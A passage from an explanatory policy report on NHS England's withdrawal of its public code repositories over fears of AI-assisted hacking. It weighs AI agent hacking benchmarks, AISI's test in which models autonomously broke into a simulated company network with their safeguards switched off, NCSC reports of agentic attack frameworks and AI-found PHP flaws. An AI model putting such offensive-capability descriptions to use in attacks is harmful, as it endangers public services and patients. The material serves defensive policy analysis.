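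There are other reasons to be careful about applying these figures to the NHS. The apps' source code was public, so the models may have seen some of it in training, which would have helped them in the runs where they weren't given it. The agents also always had the compiled app, whereas someone attacking a website has no compiled copy of the program on the server. On the other hand, the agents had only two hours, and an attacker with a week might find, by probing, flaws that someone reading the code would find in an afternoon.

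The evidence for websites is only indirect. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open source hacking agents on 50 known web vulnerabilities. The best result was 90% success when the agents were given an accurate description of each flaw. On their own, they found only about half of the flaws. Finding the flaw was the hard part, so information that makes the search easier could help attackers considerably. But source code gives an attacker much less than a description of the flaw does, because they would still have to find the flaw in the code. The gap between the two results is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on what source code could have added in that test.

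GDS calls the attacker's advantage "modest", which fits the result for phone apps. The advantage could be larger for a website whose code outsiders have never seen, but no study has measured it.

### What agents can do with compiled programs

In November, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents get without source code in *CyberBinGym*. They took 100 real vulnerabilities from 53 widely used open source projects and compiled each program twice, once with the flaw and once with the fix. The agents received both versions, stripped of names and debugging information, but no description of the flaw. They had to produce an input that broke the flawed version but not the fixed one, then use the flaw to steal a secret from a running copy of the program.

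OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, found the flaw in 88% of the tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 found it in 85%, and Kimi Code with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 64%. Turning a flaw into a theft was much harder. Codex did it in 20% of the tasks, Claude Code in 6% and Kimi Code in none. When the researchers switched on standard protections against memory errors, Codex repeated only two of its 20 successes.

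The 88% would be lower for a flaw that nobody had fixed yet, because the difference between the two versions showed the agents roughly where to look. On a subset of 20 tasks, having the fixed version raised Codex's rate of working exploits from 10% to 25%. The test also covered memory errors and similar faults, which are less common in the languages used for most websites.

AI agents can find new flaws in compiled programs too. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes tests of agents on 20 Windows software components without source code. Depending on the set-up, the agents identified 49 to 64 vulnerable functions and raised 2 to 17 false alarms. Companies that sell closed software have never been able to rely on secrecy once customers have the program, and cheap AI analysis makes secrecy even less reliable.

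For the NHS, this matters most for phone apps and software that hospitals install themselves. Hiding the source code slows attackers, but anyone who has the program can study it, and each update can reveal the flaw it fixes. Wijayadi and colleagues conclude that organisations need to install updates sooner. By contrast, a website's owner can repair its own servers before publishing the fix.

### AISI's hardest network

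On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, without human help. In April, Mythos Preview had broken into only a small, weakly defended network.

AISI spent five months building the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

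AISI apparently gave the models no source code. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, they were given only an objective, which was to take control of the machines used for research. They started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's Windows systems, and Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A person attacking closed software has to work in much the same way.

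The median break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If access to source code had halved that cost, the attacker would have saved $84, which would be unlikely to affect a ransomware gang's decision to attack a hospital.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack on a well-run organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. The network was small and had no real users.

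The result is also hard to apply to NHS England's code. Windows is one of the most studied products in the world, and the models had presumably learned a lot about it in training. A booking service that one NHS team wrote for itself is much less familiar, so an attacker would learn more from its source code. The test shows that AI can break into a protected network without being given its source code, but not how much faster the models would have been with it.

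### The attacks of autumn 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* had described real attacks a week earlier. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security testers had developed such frameworks for authorised work, and criminals combined them with cheap, freely available models. One called Artex was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

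The frameworks tried one internet-facing service after another in quick succession. They knocked some offline and broke into others, which gave the attackers a base inside the network, according to a passage quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026). None of the weaknesses was new, and ordinary attackers already had the tools, but attackers could now use them faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

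An attacker who tries every service that responds isn't choosing targets by reading their code, so they would also try a booking service whose repository is private. Martin mentions no incident that began with a public repository.

Two of the NCSC's observations are more favourable to NHS England. It warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. ControlPlane's scan showed that people leave keys in public repositories, and hiding a repository would stop newcomers from finding them there. The NCSC also said that the frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect. If closure forces attackers to probe live services, defenders currently have a fair chance of noticing them, though the NCSC doubted that this would last if future tools are stealthier.

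### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October the developers of PHP released urgent fixes for flaws that, under certain conditions, let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP is an open-source programming language, maintained by volunteers, that assembles web pages on a server. About 75% of the websites whose programming language is known use it. The flaws had been in its code for more than a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

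The security company Calif found the flaws on 1 August with the help of a large language model. Another security company, Wiz, found them using its own AI research tool and models from Google and OpenAI. Wiz wrote that before AI, the work needed to exploit the flaws would have been difficult, and repeating it on a large scale even harder.

The government took official websites offline that month because of these flaws. By the next day, 32 UK government services were offline and four more were partly unavailable, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). A Downing Street spokesperson said that no large public-facing service was affected. Xinhua named the Office for Budget Responsibility and two councils among the bodies with offline websites, but it named no NHS organisation.

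An organisation that hides its own code still depends on public code, such as the programming language and often the operating system and database. NHS England can't make any of that private. For example, two booking services that run on PHP, one with a public repository and one with a private one, would have had the same PHP flaws on 21 October. Both teams would have had to install the same update or switch the service off.

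Attackers could still have learned from a public repository which services used PHP, and which version. GDS pointed out this risk in 2017. But servers often reveal that they run PHP, and with a flaw this common an attacker can try every server they can reach. The security specialist Costin Raiu expected the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet".

The episode also supports part of NHS England's argument. AI found dangerous flaws in PHP's open code that human readers had missed for more than ten years, so PHP's popularity had not made it safe. Someone tried to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy system on 17 October, four days before the public announcement. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them, but a criminal with similar AI tools might have found them independently.

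Once the fix was public, AI tools could work out the flaw from it, which increased the danger for everyone who hadn't installed it, whether or not their own code was public. The internet monitoring firm Censys found that about 1.5 million of 2.6 million servers reported a version of PHP for which no fix existed. In its alert *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, the NCSC told UK organisations to prepare to update at once, and to consider taking offline any system they could neither update nor protect in some other way.

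### Closing code compared with fixing it faster

A simple model shows how secrecy and repair compare. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to find a flaw on any given day and takes D days on average. If the team fixes the flaw after T days, the chance that the attacker finds it first is 1 − e^(−T/D), where e ≈ 2.718.

The rates in the table are invented. They are based on the assumption that closing the code doubles the time an attacker needs, whether the flaw is easy or hard.

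| Flaw and code | Average time to find it | Chance of discovery if fixed after 60 days | Chance of discovery if fixed after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw, open code | 10 days | 99.8% | 39% |
| Easy flaw, closed code | 20 days | 95.0% | 22% |
| Hard flaw, open code | 200 days | 26% | 2.5% |
| Hard flaw, closed code | 400 days | 14% | 1.2% |

Faster repair reduces the risk more than closing the code does in both cases. If a team takes 60 days to repair an easy flaw in open code, closing the code cuts the risk from 99.8% to 95.0%, while fixing the flaw in five days cuts it to 39%. With the hard flaw, closing the code cuts the risk from 26% to 14%, and faster repair cuts it to 2.5%.

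This result follows from the example's assumptions, which make repair twelve times faster but the search only twice as long. Only the ratio of T to D matters, so closure would reduce the risk more than faster repair if it made the search more than twelve times as long. Nothing in the phone-app test suggests an effect that large. Applying the formula to the test's overall success rates gives a search only about 17% longer without the source, though this estimate is crude because some apps were much harder to break than others. At that rate, closing the code would reduce the 26% risk to about 23%.

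The benefit of closure depends heavily on how quickly attackers find flaws and how quickly those flaws are fixed. In the table, closure lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points for an easy flaw that stays live for 60 days, because the attacker has plenty of time either way. For an easy flaw fixed in five days, it lowers the risk by 17 points. For a hard flaw, the reduction is 12 points with slow repair and about one point with fast repair. If closure doubles the search time, it lowers the risk by at most 25 points, when repair takes about 1.4 times as long as searching the open code.

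Better AI models find flaws faster, which can raise or lower the value of closure. For a team that needs 60 days to fix any flaw, closure is worth 12 points when a flaw in open code takes 200 days to find. It reaches its maximum of 25 points when models cut the search to about 43 days, then falls to 5 points at 10 days and almost nothing at 5 days. NHS England could therefore have been right in April that AI made secrecy more valuable, but further progress could make it nearly worthless. Nobody has measured where NHS code falls in this range.

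A real service usually has several flaws. If it has ten hard ones that an attacker could find independently, finding the first takes 20 days on average with open code, compared with 200 days if there were only one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one within 60 days is 95% with open code and 78% with closed code. If the team fixes all ten within five days, the chances fall to 22% and 12%. Closure helps more here than it did with a single easy flaw and slow repair, but faster repair still helps much more than closure.

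The model's biggest weakness is that a team can only fix flaws it knows about. It may fix a reported flaw within the five days, but an unknown one can stay live for years. T therefore includes the time defenders need to find the flaw, which closure can also change. If outsiders stop reporting problems and the team feels less pressure to look for them, T grows. If T doubles along with D, the benefit of closure disappears. If the team instead uses the privacy to scan and repair its code, T shrinks and the benefit grows.

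A team can close its code and also fix it faster, and doing both gives the lowest risk in every row of the table. The figures count only the security benefit, so they can't show whether the extra reduction in risk is worth giving up public code.

### Copies that survive withdrawal

The calculation depends on attackers being unable to get the code once a repository is closed. That is true of code that has never been public, but it may not be if the code has been on GitHub for years.

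Developers often fork a repository, copying it to their own GitHub account so they can adapt the code. If the owner makes the original private, public forks stay public. Anyone can also clone a repository, which downloads the code with its whole history, and the owner cannot delete that copy through GitHub. Other people host copies called mirrors. GDS points out in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that researchers or attackers may already have indexed or cloned even low-profile repositories.

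Before the deadline, Eden wrote that he had helped to back up "every single NHS repository", and that others could republish the code if NHS England closed the originals. A backup on a private disk doesn't help attackers, but if anyone republishes it to keep the code available, attackers can read it too. Critics who predicted that closure wouldn't work would make that outcome more likely by republishing the code.

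The licences make republication hard to stop. The Apache licence, which is common in open source, explicitly makes permission to copy irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't use that word, but it sets no time limit, and developers generally treat its permission as permanent. NHS England can publish later versions under different terms or not at all, but it would struggle to withdraw permission for versions people already have. It could object to copies of any code it published without a licence, but that would only remove copies held by people who respect copyright, not those held by ransomware gangs.

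Eden's claim that Mythos had "likely already retained copies" of the code is weaker. AI companies train their models on large amounts of public code, very probably including some from the NHS, but training doesn't store each file the way a backup does. A model may be able to reproduce a popular program that appeared many times in its training data, but it is unlikely to reproduce an obscure clinic tool line by line. It might retain patterns in how the NHS builds its services. An attacker who wants the actual code would do better to look for a fork.

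Withdrawal is most effective against people who start looking late and don't look hard. Someone who hears about a service in December and finds no repository may give up, while a determined group will search for copies or may already have one. FSFE was right in May that withdrawal "does not make code unseen", but it can still hinder some people. The effect was probably smaller for the repositories that NHS England left public until the autumn, because the press had reported the plan months earlier, giving anyone who wanted a copy time to make one.

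### Old copies and new code

The best reply to the argument about copies is that they go out of date. The team keeps fixing flaws and changing features, so an attacker who relies on a copy from May will waste time on mistakes that are no longer there. The copy also lacks any mistakes introduced since then, which an attacker could have seen within minutes if the repository were still public.

How fast a copy of the code goes out of date depends on how often the team changes the code. If a team replaced 5% of the remaining old code each month, about 74% of the original code would still be in use after six months and 29% after two years. An attacker who copied it in May would still have a good guide to the service in November. The overall design would probably last longer than individual lines, because teams seldom change how a service's main parts fit together.

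Old code can also contain old flaws, as it did in PHP. If a service still runs code that nobody has changed for years, a copy is as useful to an attacker as the original. Hiding the repository then adds little protection, and these services are the least likely to get repairs. The case for hiding code is stronger when an active team changes it often, because copies go out of date sooner. But an active team is also more likely to fix flaws quickly, so it may have less need for secrecy.

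The reply is strongest for new services. If NHS England writes a booking service in private from the first day, nobody else has a fork or backup of the code, so NHS England gets the full benefit in the calculation. In SDLC-8, NHS England treated new and old code alike. It could have kept new code for live services private and left the existing repositories public, losing only the protection against attackers who would not have found a copy of the old code.

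## What closure costs and who can reverse it

Even a small gain in security could justify keeping NHS England's code private if nobody lost much by it. The critics say closure harms everyone who builds on the code, but seven months after the order, no published account appears to name a hospital, supplier or researcher that had to stop or change work. Näder lists the kinds of code that are no longer public but not the people who used it.

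The nearest thing to a concrete case of loss is a comment under Eden's post about the order. A reader called the closure unfortunate because an NHS module for running websites on Amazon's cloud had been "quite helpful" as an example of how to do this on a large scale. But the *NHS England* directory still listed the module among its most popular at the end of May, so it was still public.

The lack of named cases is only weak evidence that closure does no harm. Existing users keep their copies, so they lose little until the copies go out of date. Someone who would have reused a program next year will write their own instead, probably without knowing the original existed.

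### Standards that suppliers must follow

In March 2026 a health minister, Zubir Ahmed, told Parliament that NHS England helped hospital trusts with their software in ways including documentation, a developer community and "mandatory standards". He said it was using interoperability standards, which let different systems exchange information, to unify software across trusts (Parallel Parliament, *NHS Trusts*, 2026). Six weeks later NHS England issued SDLC-8, and by November some of its interoperability standards were no longer public.

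Suppose a company's software sends vaccination records from pharmacies to GPs, and NHS England adds a field for the vaccine's batch number. The company needs to know the new format and exactly what changed, which a public repository's history shows automatically. If the company misses the change, GP systems may reject its records or store them without the batch number.

When a standard is withdrawn, an established supplier still has the old version and probably a contact at NHS England. A new company has neither, so withdrawal favours existing suppliers, which is the opposite of what the government's open standards policy is meant to do.

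It isn't clear how much of this has happened. The specifications for connecting to NHS systems were still public at the end of May. Näder doesn't say which standards had gone by November, and some may be old versions that no supplier needs.

### Code behind health statistics

Most outsiders can't use real patient records to rerun the programs that produce NHS statistics, but they can read the code to find out what a figure means. For example, suppose NHS England reports that 700,000 of the 1 million women on a screening list attended, a rate of 70%. If 50,000 of the women who didn't attend had moved abroad, removing them from the list would raise the rate to 73.7%. The methods note might describe the figure only as covering "eligible women", but the code would show whether the program counted the women who had moved.

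A mistake in a program that produces statistics is harder to find when the code is private, because a researcher who doubts a figure has to ask the organisation that published it for permission to see how it was calculated. Näder doesn't name the statistics whose code NHS England withdrew, and no researcher appears to have reported being unable to check a figure for this reason.

### Shared web components

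For web components, the loss is mostly hypothetical. The main library and a version for React, a popular tool for building web pages, were still public at the end of May. If NHS England withdrew them, trusts and suppliers could keep using the copies they had.

Teams that use the library would miss later improvements. If the library's team corrected a date field that blind patients couldn't use, every website that installed the update would get the correction. Without access to the update, each team would have to notice and fix the problem itself. If that took 40 teams half a day each, they would spend 20 working days on a repair that someone had already made. The harm would be modest, but closing the library would bring almost no security benefit.

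### Sharing the code another way

NHS England could keep its repositories private and still give people much of what they need. A data standard works as well on an ordinary web page as on GitHub, as long as NHS England also publishes a list of changes. It could send statistical code to researchers who ask for it, and give suppliers accounts that let them read specific repositories. This approach would work well for standards. It would work less well for statistics, because checking them would depend on the producer's consent, and least well for reuse, because people seldom ask for a program they don't know exists.

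There is no public sign that NHS England has set up such a service or moved the withdrawn standards elsewhere. It told Digital Health News in May that it would still publish code for which there was a clear need, but it didn't say how an outsider could show that need.

Anyone can make a freedom of information request, and a public body must release the information unless an exemption applies. But NHS England could refuse if it thought the code would help criminals. It also normally has up to 20 working days to answer, while downloading a public repository takes a minute.

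### What closing and reopening the code would cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the cost. GDS warned in May that making everything private adds "delivery and policy costs", but the passage quoted in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* gives no amount. Eden wrote that tens of thousands of NHS web pages refer to the repositories and asked what it would cost to update all those pages.

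The links are probably a small problem. If 20,000 pages needed a new link and each took five minutes, the work would take about 220 days and cost £89,000 at £400 a day. Since NHS England has withdrawn only about a third of the code, the real cost would be perhaps £30,000, and a program could change many of the links automatically. Reviewing the code would cost more, about £140,000 if one person needed a day to check each of the 350 or so withdrawn repositories before reopening it. These figures are guesses, but the direct costs are probably modest for a national health service. Duplicated work and missed errors would matter more, but they are harder to measure.

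The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government this year published the code for its Homes for Ukraine data system, which it had at first kept private for commercial reasons. Before publishing, the team scanned the code for flaws and secrets, found none, and got the agreement of the ministry's cyber security staff. It also replaced realistic names and email addresses in the test data, according to Stevens, the lead developer. Checking the whole change history would have taken too long, so the team copied the current files into a new repository and kept the old one private.

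The team also limited who could change the code and which automated processes could run, because it uses GitHub to update the live system. It decided not to accept changes from outsiders. A team can let everyone read its code without having to review strangers' contributions, so that worry about openness is avoidable.

NHS England would have an easier start because its repositories were public until it withdrew them, so it would need to check only the changes made since then.

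Stevens also reported two benefits the team had not expected. GitHub gives public repositories more computing power, so the team's tests ran twice as fast. It also scans public code for flaws free of charge and offers better protection against adding passwords by mistake. Unless NHS England pays for similar tools, a team that makes its repository private for security reasons could lose some of its security checks.

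### Who can overrule NHS England

NHS England can reverse its own order. The quickest way would be for its Engineering Board to approve exceptions in groups, such as all data standards or all statistical code, which would require no change to SDLC-8. It is not publicly known whether the board could also repeal the note.

Ministers could force NHS England to reverse the closure. The Health and Care Act 2022 gave the Health Secretary a general power to direct NHS England when they consider it in the public interest, and NHS England has to comply. No minister appears to have used this power over the repositories. A formal direction may not be necessary, because one person runs technology at both NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care. Rob Thompson was chief digital, data and technology officer of both when he gave evidence in July to the House of Lords Science and Technology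 Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry.

GDS's guidance is firm, but it is only advice. The Service Standard has more force because panels use it to assess government services as teams develop them. A panel could refuse to pass a new booking service if its team had no convincing reason to hide the code. But panels assess services one at a time and cannot order NHS England to reopen hundreds of old repositories.

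GDS's strongest influence used to come from spending controls. Ian Murray, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, explained the system in an answer of 25 March (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Public bodies needed DSIT's approval before they committed money to a public-facing digital service costing more than £100,000 over its lifetime. The threshold for other technology was £1 million. Officials compared each proposal with the Technology Code of Practice and the Service Standard, so they could question a plan to keep the code closed.

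Those controls ended on 31 March, four weeks before SDLC-8. Since 1 April each department has been accountable for applying the standards to its own digital spending, and DSIT checks a project only if it costs more than the limit the Treasury has set for that department. For most NHS England projects, the health department presumably now does the check, and its technology chief is also NHS England's. The old controls would not have stopped the closure, since making a repository private requires no spending approval. But GDS has lost an opportunity to insist on open code when NHS England pays for something new.

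NHS England has not claimed to be exempt from the standards, and in December 2025 it told Digital Health News that it followed them. Kimmich and John write that it has considerable independence from central digital governance and that GDS standards are enforced inconsistently. They also argue that a public body's autonomy doesn't allow it to contradict settled policy without a credible technical reason. That is a reasonable principle for government, but NHS England has contradicted policy in this way for seven months, and GDS has had no obvious way to stop it.

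Kimmich and John point to the United States as a warning about weak enforcement. US federal agencies had to obtain written assurances that their software suppliers followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it unproven and burdensome. Kimmich and John conclude that a rule based on paperwork is easy to abolish, and that enforcement should rely on evidence people can observe. The openness rule could be enforced this way, because anyone can see whether a repository is public. GDS could regularly publish the number of open repositories each public body has, and ask for the threat model behind every large fall.

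GDS probably can't rely on a law to make public bodies publish code. Kimmich and John describe the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in September, as covering incident reporting and risk management. Nothing in their account suggests that it would require publication.

### What the merger would change

The Health Bill would abolish NHS England, which would simplify the question of authority. In *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, Collis (2026) expected peers to scrutinise the bill closely when it returned to the Lords on 13 October. If it passes on the government's timetable, the health department will control the code within about four months. Ministers would no longer have to direct a separate organisation, and they would have to answer in Parliament for their own department departing from government policy.

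The code could still stay closed, because the department would probably inherit SDLC-8 along with the repositories, and the rule would continue until somebody withdrew it. A reorganisation on this scale also gives managers more urgent things to do. Some of the engineers who know what the old repositories contain may leave, which would slow the review before reopening. Peers could in principle amend the bill to require publication, and that would bind the department.

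### Petitions and an unanswered request

The open letter at keepthingsopen.com had 74 signatures when Digital Health News reported on the order, and more than 2,000 by mid-May. Many signatories probably work in technology, since the letter spread through software blogs and forums. NHS England did not change its policy in response.

A petition on Parliament's website did much worse, with 101 signatures in June, probably soon after it opened. In *Reverse NHS England's decision to make its code repositories closed-source*, Beedell (2026) asked for a return to the NHS service standard's rule on open code. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, about a hundred times the June total, and Parliament considers a debate at 100,000. The petition closes on 10 December.

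Eden's freedom of information request could reveal more than either, because he asked for the reasons behind the decision. He sent it around the start of May, so the normal time limit would have run out in early June. Kimmich and John wrote that it was still pending in September, and no answer appears to have been published since. Such a delay is unusual. NHS England resolved 90% of the valid requests it received between January and March (1,047 of 1,157) within 20 working days, according to its *Freedom of information quarterly update*. The law allows extra time to weigh the public interest in releasing sensitive material, which may explain part of the wait. Eden can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order NHS England to respond.

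MPs appear to have asked no written questions about the closure, although Eden urged his readers to email their MPs. Murray's and Ahmed's answers both date from March, before the order, so ministers have not had to say in a written answer whether they support it. An MP could use one written question to ask the health department how many exceptions the Engineering Board has approved and when the assessment of AI will end.

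### Whether other public bodies have followed

GDS feared that other organisations would copy NHS England's reasoning. No other public body, in Britain or abroad, is known to have closed its code in general because of AI. Kimmich and John write that technology teams in the European Union, Australia, Canada and the United States are receiving similar warnings about AI attacks and that managers there are likely to respond by closing code, but they give no examples of teams that have done so.

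Other parts of the British government have also removed repositories. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes the contents of uk-gov-mirror, the archive behind the FSFE's count of withdrawals. They include climate-related work from the Met Office Informatics Lab, and much of the rest is website code and data analysis programs. List found little to worry about in the material itself, but was concerned that the government could remove more important code without notice. The article gives no reasons for the removals, and some may be routine, so they aren't evidence that other bodies were following NHS England's example.

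The housing ministry made the opposite decision about one system, but that doesn't show what the rest of government will do. An unannounced shift towards closed code would also be hard to see from outside, because teams can start new projects in private repositories without withdrawing any public code.
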